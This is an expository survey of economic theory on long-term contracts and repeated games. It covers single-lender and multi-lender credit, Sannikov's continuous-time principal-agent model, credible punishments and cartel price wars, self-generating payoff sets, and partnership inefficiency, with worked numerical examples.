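A single lender can subsidise the agent in bad periods and recover the money in good ones. But an agent with a high income could report a low one to get the subsidy. To prevent this, the lender makes anyone who reports a low income give up a large amount of future wealth. The agent is well protected against bad periods but gradually uses up his wealth to pay for it.

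This arrangement fails when there are many lenders. An agent with a high income could claim the subsidy from one lender and save it with another, so no lender can afford to offer it. The agent can only borrow in bad periods and save in good ones. The martingale is now the value to him of an extra unit of wealth, rather than the reciprocal of that value. It approaches zero by the same reasoning, but here that means his wealth grows without limit.

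Even so, the agent would choose the single lender at the start, because 0.990 is more than 0.975. He escapes poverty only if he can't sign away his right to deal with other lenders. Myerson compares this restriction with Solon's law in ancient Athens, which barred citizens from offering themselves as collateral for loans.

Myerson finds the same contrast when income is visible but effort is hidden. In his example with a single lender, the agent's equivalent sure income rises from 0.265 without credit to 0.477, while his expected wealth falls by 0.022 per period. The model sets no lower limit on wealth, though Myerson acknowledges that in reality, people who became poor enough would rebel or flee.

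### Retirement at both ends

A different long-run pattern appears when the agent's utility can't fall below a fixed level. Sannikov studied this case in continuous time, where output arrives as a steady flow with random disturbances, and the principal adjusts pay and promises at every moment. Utility and profit are now averages, on the scale of a single period's payoff. If ρ is the rate at which both players discount the future, the agent's promised utility changes over a short time dt by

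dU = ρ(U − u(w) + Q(a))dt + ρY(dX − a dt).

The first term tracks the utility the principal owes the agent. This debt grows with interest at the rate ρ and falls as she delivers utility through pay. If she asks for effort, she owes the agent more to compensate for it. The second term provides the incentive, raising promised utility when actual output, dX, exceeds expected output, a dt, and lowering it when output falls short. Y measures how strongly promised utility responds to the difference.

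The agent chooses the effort that maximises Ya − Q(a). To get effort a, the principal therefore sets Y equal to Q′(a), the marginal cost of that effort. A stronger response would only expose him to more risk. Her profit satisfies

V(U) = max {a − w + V′(U)(U − u(w) + Q(a)) + ½ρσ²Q′(a)²V″(U)},

where σ measures the size of the random disturbances. She weighs current profit, a − w, against the cost of changing what she owes and the cost of making the promise risky. This is an ordinary differential equation, which a computer can solve far more easily than Phelan and Townsend's long series of linear programs. Sannikov notes that his solutions closely resemble theirs.

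In the model, wages can't be negative and the agent gets zero utility from a wage of zero. An agent who never works therefore gets at least zero utility, whatever the principal does. If the agent's promised utility falls to zero, the principal can keep that promise only by never paying him again, and he stops working for good.

The agent also stops working for good if his promised utility rises high enough. Extra money is worth little to someone who already has a lot, so paying him for effort becomes too expensive. The worked example has a similar limit if good output is worth 1 more to the principal than bad, so that work brings her an extra 0.4 per period. Once the agent is promised more than about 5.8, keeping him working for ever would cost her more than this 0.4 per period, and she would do better to let him stop and pay him a fixed wage of 0.78 or more.

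Between the two ends, effort can rise and then fall as promised utility grows. When promised utility is low, the principal may pay the agent nothing for a probationary period, which moves promised utility away from the lower end as fast as possible. In Sannikov's main numerical example, where u(w) = √w, promised utility tends to rise, and an agent who starts near the bottom is more likely to retire rich than to end with nothing. Across many such agents, inequality grows over time while average effort falls.

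Outside jobs and promotions change what happens at the ends of the range of promised utility. If the agent can take another job, he quits before his promised utility reaches zero. The principal then pays him less at first and more later, which keeps him away from the point where he would quit. If she can train him for a more productive job, she may promote him at the point where she would otherwise have let him retire. She waits until then because training is costly and makes him more attractive to other employers.

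Permanent retirement also depends on the two players being equally patient. A principal who is more patient than the agent may let him rest for a while and then put him back to work.

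## Finding every equilibrium payoff, and the harshest credible threat

Spear and Srivastava's principal can promise the agent any future utility she can deliver, because she has committed to the contract. Without commitment, players believe a promise or a threat only if carrying it out would be part of an equilibrium. The payoffs they can achieve today therefore depend on the payoffs they could achieve tomorrow. In an infinitely repeated game these two sets of payoffs are the same, because the game looks the same from every period, so the problem is circular. Economists worked out how to solve it in the 1980s, first for actions that everyone can see and then for hidden ones.

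### One punishment for each player

In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) proved that when players can see one another's actions, they can support any equilibrium outcome with one path that they intend to follow and one punishment path for each player. A player's punishment starts whenever he deviates and is the same whatever he did, so the strategy doesn't need a different punishment for every possible offence. If he deviates from the punishment itself, it starts again from the beginning.

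The harshest credible punishment for a player who deviates is the equilibrium that is worst for him. Whatever follows a deviation in any equilibrium must also be an equilibrium, so it gives the deviator at least his worst equilibrium payoff. Switching to his worst equilibrium instead never makes deviating more attractive, and it changes nothing as long as everyone complies. Finding each player's worst equilibrium is therefore enough to determine which outcomes are possible.

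This works only if a worst equilibrium exists. *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) lists sufficient conditions: each player's set of actions is closed and bounded, payoffs vary continuously with actions, and the repeated game has at least one equilibrium in pure strategies, which involve no randomising. Discounting also matters because, as Abreu notes, players who don't discount the future may need to vary the punishment with the deviation.

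The one-period equilibrium is not always the harshest credible threat. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, works through an example from Abreu's article in which two firms choose a low, medium or high output each period. Each cell gives firm 1's payoff, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: medium | Firm 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Firm 1: medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
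| Firm 1: high | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

If they play once, both produce medium output and get 7 each, although each would get 10 if both produced low output. In the repeated game, the threat of returning to medium output for ever keeps them at low output if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, so δ must be at least 5/8.

Less patient firms can use a harsher threat. After any deviation, both produce high output for one period, earning −15 each, and then return to low output. A firm could earn 0 instead of −15 by producing low output during the punishment, but then the punishment would start again. It accepts the punishment if −15(1 − δ) + 10δ is at least 0, so δ need only be at least 3/5.

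A separate punishment for each firm works at an even lower δ. In the first period, the offender produces medium output while the other firm produces high output, which gives the offender −4. After that, the offender produces low output while the other firm produces medium, which gives the offender 3 per period. The offender accepts this if δ is at least 4/7 (about 0.571). At 4/7, the whole punishment is worth 0 to the offender, and no threat can be harsher, because a firm can guarantee itself at least 0 by producing low output. The other firm is willing to carry out the punishment because it gets 5 in the first period and 15 in each period after that.

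A punishment worth 0 would prevent cheating at any δ above 1/3. The difficulty in this example is getting the offender to go along with his own punishment.

Abreu's result also requires players to move simultaneously, but in Radner's game the agent hears the principal's scheme before he chooses his effort. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that a single punishment for each player may not be enough when players move in turn within a period.

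In their simplest example, a firm can stay out of a market, enter on a small scale or enter on a large scale. The incumbent can fight only small-scale entry. The entrant gets 0 if it stays out and 3 if it enters on a large scale. If it enters on a small scale, it gets 6 if the incumbent doesn't fight and 1 if it does. Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff from 6 to 5. In a second and final period, the two firms play a game with three equilibria, which give both of them 6, 4 or 2.

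To keep the entrant out, the incumbent must be willing to fight. The firms must therefore play a better second-period equilibrium if the incumbent fights, worth 4 to each firm, than if it gives in, worth 2. If large-scale entry also led to the equilibrium worth 4, the entrant would get 3 + 4 = 7, more than the 0 + 6 it gets by staying out. Large-scale entry must therefore lead to the equilibrium worth 2, so two offences by the same player need different punishments. This complication disappears when players are very patient, because even small differences in future payoffs then outweigh anything they could gain within a period.

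### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Players never have to carry out a threat that works if they can see one another's actions, but they may have to if they see only a noisy signal. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand. A low price could mean that a member has produced too much or that demand has fallen.

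The firms agree on a trigger price, and they all restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below it, they return to the one-period equilibrium for T − 1 periods and then restrict output again. They sell identical goods in a single market, so they cannot punish one firm and spare the others.

A firm that exceeds its share earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no firm ever cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand, not cheating, is to blame, but each joins in because it expects the others to. If they ignored low prices, no firm would have a reason to restrict output the rest of the time.

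Let F be the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period. The firms then keep a share

(1 − δ) / [1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F]

of what they would gain if they could restrict output without interruption. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, F = 0.025 and T = 11. On average, 40 weeks of restraint end in a price war that lasts ten weeks. With a weekly δ of 0.999, the firms keep about 80% of the gain. Porter had estimated similar figures for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

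Economists had usually taken repeated price collapses as evidence that a cartel kept breaking down, and some had argued that the authorities therefore did not need to intervene. In Green and Porter's model, these collapses are part of how a successful cartel operates.

The firms also choose to restrict output less than a monopolist would, because a more modest agreement is less tempting to break and needs fewer or shorter price wars to support it. Green and Porter assumed that the firms would punish by returning to the one-period equilibrium, but Abreu's example shows that harsher threats can be credible.

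### Replacing strategies with payoffs

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found a way to search through all possible punishments at once. They describe the future only by the payoff it promises each player, much as Spear and Srivastava describe a contract by the agent's promised utility. Each combination of promised payoffs must be one that an equilibrium can deliver.

The method uses perfect public equilibria, in which strategies depend only on signals that everyone has seen and are best responses to each other after every public history. Subgame perfection is of little use here, as in Radner's game, but all the players know the public history, so they can predict how the others will play from then on.

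Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, sets out the steps for games with finitely many actions and signals. Let g_i(a) be player i's expected payoff in the current period when the players take actions a, and let π(y | a) be the probability of signal y. Take any set W of payoff combinations. The actions a and payoffs v are enforceable on W if one can attach to each signal y a promise w(y) from W such that, for every player i,

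v_i = (1 − δ)g_i(a) + δ Σ π(y | a)w_i(y),

and, for any other action a_i′ that he could take while the others keep to a,

v_i ≥ (1 − δ)g_i(a_i′, a₋ᵢ) + δ Σ π(y | a_i′, a₋ᵢ)w_i(y).

These are the promise-keeping and incentive constraints of the single-agent contract, with one of each for every player. B(W) is the set of payoffs v that are enforceable on W with some choice of actions.

Let E be the set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs. Then E = B(E), a result that Abreu and his co-authors call factorisation. Any equilibrium consists of actions today and an equilibrium from tomorrow on, so its payoffs belong to B(E). Conversely, if a combination of payoffs belongs to B(E), the players can achieve it in equilibrium by taking the enforced actions today and then playing the equilibrium that delivers the payoffs promised for the signal they see.

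E is the largest set that satisfies this equation, but it may not be the only one. For example, if the one-period game has only one equilibrium, the set containing only that equilibrium's payoffs also satisfies the equation.

### Why a self-generating set contains only equilibrium payoffs

A set W is self-generating if W ⊆ B(W), which means that the players can support every payoff in W with actions today and promised future payoffs from W. The central theorem in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* is that every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff.

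To prove it, take any v in W. Because v is enforceable on W, some actions and promises support it. The players take those actions and see a signal y. They must then deliver the promised payoff w(y), which is also in W and so has its own supporting actions and promises. Repeating this step specifies what the players do after every possible public history.

The resulting strategies deliver v, and no player can gain by deviating from them. As in the single-agent contract, this holds because the promises are bounded and discounted, and the incentive constraints make deviating in any single period unprofitable.

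An economist can therefore prove that a payoff is possible by finding a small set of payoffs that support one another, without solving the whole game.

### A worked example with two payoffs

Levin does this for a noisy prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 on average if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 2 and the other gets −1. They can't see each other's actions, but after each period both see a good or a bad signal. The probability of a good signal is p if both cooperate, q if one defects and r if both defect. Let p = 0.9, q = 0.5, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.95.

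The set {0.567, 0.716}, where each number is a payoff that both players get, is then self-generating. Both players cooperate to deliver 0.716 and defect to deliver 0.567. In either case, they are promised 0.716 for the next period after a good signal and 0.567 after a bad one.

| Promise | Action | Payoff from complying | Payoff from deviating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Cooperate | 0.716 | 0.710 |
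| Low | Defect | 0.567 | 0.560 |

The entries in the first row, for example, are

0.05(1) + 0.95[0.9(0.716) + 0.1(0.567)] = 0.716 and

0.05(2) + 0.95[0.5(0.716) + 0.5(0.567)] = 0.710.

In general, if v is the low payoff and v′ the high one, the gap between them must satisfy

δ(p − q)(v′ − v) ≥ 1 − δ and δ(q − r)(v′ − v) ≤ 1 − δ.

The gap must be large enough to stop a player from defecting when both should cooperate, but small enough that neither cooperates alone during the punishment in the hope of ending it early. (Levin's proof prints the second inequality the wrong way round, although his stated result is correct.) Here the left-hand sides of the two inequalities are 0.057 and 0.043, and 1 − δ is 0.05. The same strategies work at any δ above about 0.909.

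Cooperation lasts ten periods on average and punishment lasts five, so the players spend a third of their time punishing each other even though neither ever cheats. Their payoff from the start of the game is 0.716, compared with 1 if cooperation never broke down.

### Finding the whole set

Levin's two payoffs belong to E, but other payoffs may too. To find all of E, one can start with a set that certainly contains it, such as all feasible payoffs, and apply B repeatedly. Each round removes the payoffs that players could support only by promising payoffs already excluded. After k rounds, the remaining payoffs are those that players could support if their incentives had to hold for only k periods and they could then receive any feasible payoffs.

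No round removes any payoff in E, because E = B(E). Manea's slides also prove that the payoffs that survive every round form a self-generating set, so they all belong to E. The proof relies on the sets of actions and signals being finite. It also shows that E includes its boundary, so best and worst equilibria exist.

The equilibrium payoffs of the noisy prisoner's dilemma are easy to work out if both players always act alike and can base their actions on a public coin toss. These payoffs form an interval. Its lower end is 0, because the players can defect forever, which gives each of them 0, and neither can be forced below that.

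For the upper end, note that a player who defects raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.5. A bad signal must therefore lower his future payoff by at least 0.05/(0.95 × 0.4), or about 0.132. If U is the highest promise left after one round, the highest payoff left after the next is

0.05 + 0.95(U − 0.1 × 0.132) = 0.0375 + 0.95U.

| Rounds | Highest symmetric payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
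| 1 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.900 |
| 50 | 0.769 |
| 100 | 0.751 |

Levin's strategies fall short of the 0.75 limit because they lower future payoffs by 0.149 after a bad signal, more than the 0.132 needed.

Asymmetric payoffs are much harder to compute, because the set gains more corners with each round. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) gives a procedure for games with up to three actions per player and four signals. In another noisy prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, the exact calculation took about 64 hours to reach the seventeenth round. Smoothing out minor corners of the set cut the time to about ten minutes. At a δ of 0.8 or lower, only perpetual defection remained an equilibrium.

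In a second example, with two competing firms and four signals, the equilibrium set at δ = 0.9 covered almost every feasible payoff that gave each firm at least what it could secure alone. But stopping the calculation after finitely many rounds gives only an upper bound, so in the table above, ten rounds are not enough to rule out 0.9.

If the players have a public coin, greater patience never removes an equilibrium payoff. Suppose certain promises support an equilibrium payoff v at one discount factor. At a higher discount factor, the players can move every promise part of the way towards v. The differences between promises shrink, but the players now care more about the future, so their incentives stay the same.

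Without a coin, this can fail. In another of Ray's examples, two periods of punishment hold a player exactly to the least he could secure alone when δ is about 0.707. At a slightly higher δ, two periods are too mild to do this and three are too harsh for the players to accept.

### Only the extremes are needed

The best symmetric equilibrium in the example requires future payoffs of 0.75 after a good signal and about 0.618 after a bad one. The players can achieve the 0.618 by randomizing between the best and worst symmetric equilibria, so they don't need a separate equilibrium with that payoff. After a bad signal, they toss a weighted coin and defect for ever with probability 17.5%. Otherwise they carry on as if the signal had been good.

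Abreu and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call the bang-bang property. If payoffs can be enforced with promises from a compact set W (one that is bounded and includes its boundary), they can also be enforced with promises from only the extreme points of W. These are the points that do not lie between two other points of W, such as the corners of a polygon.

The theorem assumes finitely many actions and a signal, such as a price, that varies continuously and has the same range of possible values whatever the players do. This signal can replace the coin. If a scheme attaches an intermediate promise to a range of prices, the players can instead divide that range into many tiny pieces and attach an extreme promise to each, in proportions that leave the average unchanged for every action. In a 1986 working paper, Abreu and colleagues also report that the best schemes must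 use extreme promises.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti had first found the property in the Green–Porter cartel. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986) showed that in one of the best symmetric equilibria, firms use only two output levels and divide prices into two groups. After each period, the firms either restart the best equilibrium or switch to the worst one. They do not need to play the one-period equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, as they do in Green and Porter's model.

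Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains the reason. If the firms punish mildly after many different prices, some of those prices will be poor evidence of cheating. With a severe punishment, they can respond only to the prices that are the best evidence.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this if the bad signal comes in two forms, terrible and poor. The probability of a terrible signal is 0.02 when both players cooperate and 0.25 when one defects, and the probability of a poor signal is 0.08 when both cooperate and 0.25 when one defects. If the players treat both signals alike, their best payoff is still 0.75. If they punish only after a terrible signal, they need a bigger punishment, which lowers future payoffs by 0.229 instead of 0.132. But they impose it a fifth as often, and their payoff rises to 0.913.

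When actions are visible, players can threaten harsh punishments without anyone ever suffering them. Innocent players do suffer when signals are noisy, but harsh punishments still help because players can punish less often.

### A visible principal and a hidden agent

Radner's game combines the two cases, because everyone sees the principal's schemes but only the agent sees his effort. The players can therefore avoid punishing the principal unless she has broken the agreement, but they will sometimes punish the agent for a bad outcome even though he kept it.

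The earlier example, in which the agent's utility from a wage is √w and his cost of effort is a²/2, shows how the method works. Let δ = 0.9, and suppose the players can use a public coin. The following three payoff pairs form a self-generating set.

| Terms | Wage for success | Wage for failure | Effort | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.49 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
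| Probation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.125 |
| One-period equilibrium | 1/3 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.167 |

The payoffs include everything the players expect from that point on. The relationship starts on regular terms. After each failure, the agent has an 11.7% chance of being put on probation. While on probation he earns nothing, but each success gives him a 58.5% chance of returning to regular terms.

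On regular terms, the wage makes success worth 0.7 to the agent in current utility. Success also removes the risk of probation, which adds 0.1 to its value. He therefore chooses an effort of 0.8, at which his marginal cost is 0.8. On probation he is unpaid, but success is still worth 0.5 to him because it gives him a chance of returning to regular terms, so he chooses an effort of 0.5.

If the principal ever announces a different scheme, the agent plays his short-term best reply, and both then play the one-period equilibrium forever. She would get at most 0.385, less than she gets on regular terms or during probation. She therefore won't change the scheme, even to keep the agent on probation after the coin has released him.

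Both players do better on regular terms than in the one-period equilibrium. This improvement is possible at a δ of 0.9, whereas a 36-period review required about 0.994. Probation is also a harsher threat than Radner's penalty phase because it leaves the agent with 0.125 instead of 0.167. The principal does not lose by imposing it.

The principal's own incentives limit how harsh probation can be. Suppose the coin released the agent less often, so he worked at only 0.3 while on probation. His payoff there would fall to 0.045, but the principal's would fall to 0.334, and she would rather break the agreement and get 0.385. The threat would therefore not be credible, even though the agent could not avoid it.

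These three pairs are only a small part of the equilibrium set, and other schemes do better. Finding the whole set of payoffs is simpler when the players can make voluntary payments to each other. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that simple equilibria can then achieve every perfect public equilibrium payoff at any discount factor. In these equilibria, the players keep the same terms as long as they comply, and a short, harsh punishment followed by better treatment deters deviations. Watson's *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (2021) builds on the same recursive method to study a principal and agent who rely partly on the courts and partly on self-enforcement.

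### What pure and public strategies leave out

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti consider only pure strategies. Manea shows that these can always be rewritten as public strategies. A player who never randomises can work out his own past actions from the public signals, so his private memory adds nothing unless he has deviated.

When players randomise, each privately knows which action he took. Suppose that two partners see only whether their joint project goes badly, which happens with probability 0.3 if both work, 0.4 if one idles and 0.9 if both idle. A partner who worked learns little from a bad result, since it is only 1.33 times as likely if the other idled, but for a partner who idled it is 2.25 times as likely. Each could therefore idle occasionally at random and punish the other for a bad result only when he had idled himself. His decision to punish would then depend on his own past action,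 which the other partner can't see.

Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that private strategies can sometimes use information better than public ones and make the players better off. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, had already constructed an equilibrium in private strategies for a partnership with two signals, and both partners do better in it than in the best symmetric public equilibrium. The 0.75 in the worked example is therefore a limit on symmetric public strategies, and it may not apply to other equilibria.

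The recursive method does not extend easily to private strategies. Once players act on private memories, each has to guess what the others remember, and these guesses depend on the history of play. The rest of the game then has a different structure from the game at the start, so E = B(E) no longer holds.

*Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) gives a condition under which a recursive calculation sets an upper limit on two players' equilibrium payoffs, even if each sees only a private signal.

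Equilibria that depend on randomising are also open to doubt, because a player randomises only if he is exactly indifferent between two actions, and a small change in δ usually destroys that indifference. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies public strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. It shows that, in almost all games with imperfect public monitoring, players using such strategies randomise only when they are playing an equilibrium of the one-period game.

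The restriction to public strategies matters less in Radner's game than in a partnership. The principal has no private information, so whatever strategy she uses, the agent has a best reply that does not depend on his own past efforts.

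## When punishment must waste value and when it need not

Radner's review strategies bring a principal and agent arbitrarily close to efficiency if both are patient enough. Two partners who can't observe each other's effort may not get that close, even if they are patient. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership in which every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the partners are.

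### Two partners and one result

Each partner i chooses an effort aᵢ that the other can't see. Their venture succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each of them and failure is worth 0. Effort costs partner i qaᵢ², so on average he gets a₁ + a₂ − qaᵢ².

A partner who works harder bears the whole cost but gets only half the benefit. In the one-period equilibrium, each partner therefore chooses an effort of 1/(2q), although both would be better off if each chose 1/q. With q = 2.8, the payoffs are as follows.

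| Arrangement | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-period equilibrium | 0.179 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.5 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Efficient effort, shared equally | 0.357 | 71% | 0.357 |

In the best equilibrium, each partner exerts effort ½, which makes success certain, so a failure would prove that someone shirked. After a failure, they would play the one-period equilibrium forever. This threat sustains their effort if δ is at least about 0.982. They never have to carry it out, so the only waste comes from working harder than is efficient.

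Sharing the payoffs unequally doesn't solve the problem. The two payoffs add up to at most 0.600 in any equilibrium, but to at least 0.603 in every efficient arrangement that leaves neither partner with a negative payoff. If q is 3 or more, repetition can't raise the partners' total payoff. The published proof covers only strategies without randomising. Radner and colleagues state that the result also holds for randomised strategies, but they omit the long argument.

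### Why patience does not help

Suppose the partners aim for a lower effort a, at which they fail with probability 1 − 2a. A little more effort costs a partner 2qa per unit and brings him only 1 in current benefit. He makes the effort only if success also improves his prospects by 2qa − 1, measured in units of one period's payoff. If the partners are already in their best equilibrium, success can't make their joint prospects any better. Failure must therefore make them worse, which costs each partner (1 − 2a)(2qa − 1) per period on average. He is left with

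2a − qa² − (1 − 2a)(2qa − 1) = 1 − 2qa + 3qa².

The expression does not depend on the discount factor. At the efficient effort of 0.357, the partners would fail 29% of the time, and each failure would have to lower each partner's payoff by 1. That would leave each with 0.071, far less than in the one-period equilibrium. The expression is highest at one of the two extremes, a = 1/(2q) or a = ½, so the partners do best either to ignore the results or to make success certain.

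The noisy prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. Its symmetric payoffs can't exceed 0.75, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, shows that this limit is the same at every δ high enough to support cooperation (above about 0.77 here). At δ = 0.999, the players need to defect forever after only 0.33% of bad signals, compared with 17.5% at δ = 0.95, but they lose about fifty times as much when cooperation ends.

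The players can't avoid the loss by punishing only one of them. If a bad signal moved value from player 1 to player 2, player 1 would have a reason to cooperate, but player 2 would have even more reason to defect.

Longer reviews don't help the partners either. Radner's agent can secure almost v̂ by working in good faith, which limits how often he will let himself fail. A partner has no such guarantee, because the other partner's slacking can make him fail a review.

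### A jump at the limit

Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, proved that partners who do not discount the future and care only about their long-run average payoffs can sustain efficient efforts even if they see only the joint results. With q = 2.8, each partner can therefore get 0.357 when δ equals 1, but they can't both get more than 0.300 at any δ below 1.

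Without discounting, the partners can wait as long as they like for evidence and then punish each other, provided that, when both work, punishments take up a vanishing share of periods. Once they discount the future, even a single period of shirking brings a real gain. Each period's result must then affect their future payoffs, and each failure caused by bad luck adds to the waste.

The payoffs of a principal and agent approach the efficient level as δ approaches 1, so there is no such jump. Radner suggested in 1985 that this might make principal-agent relationships particularly important in decentralised organisations.

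Radner and colleagues explain the difference by how many players' actions are hidden. A player whose actions are hidden is punished after bad results and must do better than average after good ones to make up for it. If both partners' efforts are hidden, both must do better than average after a success, which is impossible if the average is already efficient. If only the agent's effort is hidden, the principal can do worse whenever the agent does better.

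Citing a working paper by Fudenberg and Maskin, they also wrote that their example was fully representative of partnerships. Later work showed that partners can do much better if they see more than one shared result.

### Telling the players apart

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, found that sufficiently patient players can sustain payoffs arbitrarily close to efficiency, as long as everyone prefers those payoffs to a one-period equilibrium. The main requirement is that the public signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's, meaning that for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the threat of harsher punishments extends the result to nearly all feasible payoffs that give each player more than he could secure alone.

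Wolitzky illustrates the idea with a separate signal about each player. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a player's own signal is good with probability 0.9 if he cooperates and 0.5 if he defects. After a bad signal about himself, he pays the other player 2.5. Defecting raises his expected payment from 0.25 to 1.25, which cancels his gain of 1. When both cooperate, each expects to pay 0.25 and receive 0.25, so each gets the full payoff of 1 instead of 0.75, even though their actions are hidden. The threat of permanent defection deters a player from refusing to pay if δ is at least about 0.71.

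Without money, the players have to transfer value through their future behaviour. For example, player 1 might cooperate for a while as player 2 defects. This wastes value, because their combined payoff is then 1 per period instead of 2. In the proof of the general theorem, the players therefore aim slightly below full efficiency, at a point on a smooth curve of payoff pairs. The curve is almost straight over a short distance, so transferring a little value from one player to the other wastes almost nothing. More patient players need smaller transfers, and the waste vanishes as δ approaches 1.

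Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of one lemma about such transfers. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin gave a correct proof in *Erratum*, leaving the lemma unchanged.

### How many signals the players need

If two players have m and n actions, the strongest version of the condition requires at least m + n − 1 different signals. Two partners who each choose between working and idling therefore need three signals, but the partners in the 1986 example see only two, success and failure. A blog summary, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), quotes the three economists as saying that the example depends on having few outcomes compared with the number of actions. They add that the cartels studied by Green and Porter and by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti are inefficient only because the firms must all behave alike. Even slightly asymmetric equilibria would restore the folk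 theorem.

The prisoner's dilemma with terrible and poor signals shows how a slight asymmetry can help. Let the signals have the following probabilities.

| Actions | Terrible | Poor | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| One defects | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Both defect | 70% | 10% | 20% |

If both players are supposed to cooperate all the time, the signals can't show which of them defected, and the best symmetric payoff is 0.913. Suppose instead they agree that player 2 will defect at random in 10% of periods. If player 1 defects, he sometimes does so when player 2 does too, so terrible signals become more common than poor ones (29.5% against 23.5%). If player 2 defects all the time while player 1 cooperates, each signal has a probability of 25%. The relative frequency of terrible and poor signals therefore helps to show which player broke the agreement.

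The players can enforce the agreement by moving 27.7 in value from player 1 to player 2 after a terrible signal, and 43.4 from player 2 to player 1 after a poor one, relative to what they get after a good signal. If these transfers waste nothing, the players get 0.95 each on average. They can get closer to 1 by having player 2 defect less often, but this weakens the evidence, so the transfers must be larger. Without money, only very patient players can make transfers this large while losing little value. Player 2 must also be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the arrangement is fragile.

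### Collective punishment in large groups

Punishing everyone together works much worse in a large group. Suppose 100 people each get 1 per period when all work, and each can gain 1 by shirking. Each produces a good result with probability 0.9 when working and 0.5 when shirking. If the group can only punish all its members at once, its best rule is to punish when the number of good results falls below some threshold.

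To keep the expected loss from punishment below the value of cooperation, the group must punish only when fewer than 68 of the 100 results are good. One person's shirking is then so unlikely to trigger the punishment that deterring it requires each member to lose the equivalent of about three billion periods of cooperation when the group does punish. If each person paid a fine for his own bad results, a fine of 2.5 would be enough.

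Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that collective punishment can support cooperation only if the players' patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with the size of the group. Targeted punishment requires far less patience, but the information the group needs still grows in proportion to its size. Their example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales and punishes offenders individually, with penalties ranging from fines to the seizure of their farms. Its members do not appear to fear a general price war.

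### When only the agent's effort is hidden

A principal and agent can easily tell the principal's deviations from the agent's. If the principal changes her scheme, everyone sees it, and slacking by the agent could not look like such a change.

Levin notes that the full theorem also requires at least as many signals as a player has actions, so that the signals can distinguish all his actions. Radner's model doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent chooses among many levels of effort but produces only success or failure. But in this model it is enough that the agent's deviations look different from the principal's and that some reward for success makes the target effort the agent's best choice.

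In the running example, the agent's prospects must be 0.833 better after a success than after a failure, to match his marginal cost of effort at the target. Near the target, giving him one more unit of utility lowers the principal's payoff by 1.2, so her prospects are 1 lower after a success than after a failure. In effect, she gives him the full value of each success, as if she had sold him the enterprise, but spreads the payment over the rest of the relationship.

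The agent bears little risk in any one period, and the principal recovers after his failures what she gives up after his successes. The remaining risk lowers her payoff by roughly 0.005 per period at δ = 0.9 and 0.0005 at δ = 0.99. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, where the players can't punish one player without punishing the other, they lose 0.25 per period at both values of δ.

### Why exact efficiency usually stays out of reach

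A small loss remains at any δ below 1, and Levin gives a short proof that players usually can't eliminate it. Some efficient payoff pairs, such as the target pair's 0.473 and 0.253, aren't averages of other feasible pairs. The players can average exactly such a pair over the whole game only if they expect it in every period, so their expected future payoffs must be the same after every signal that can occur while they keep to the agreement.

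If the same signals are possible whatever the players do, a player who deviates faces no penalty, so he will keep to the agreement only if it already serves his short-term interest, as the one-period equilibrium does. Radner's agent would therefore idle if paid a fixed wage.

The proof does not apply when a deviation can produce a signal that would otherwise be impossible. If q = 2 in the 1986 partnership, the efficient effort is exactly ½ each, so a failure again proves that someone shirked. The partners can then achieve exact efficiency at any δ above about 0.89.

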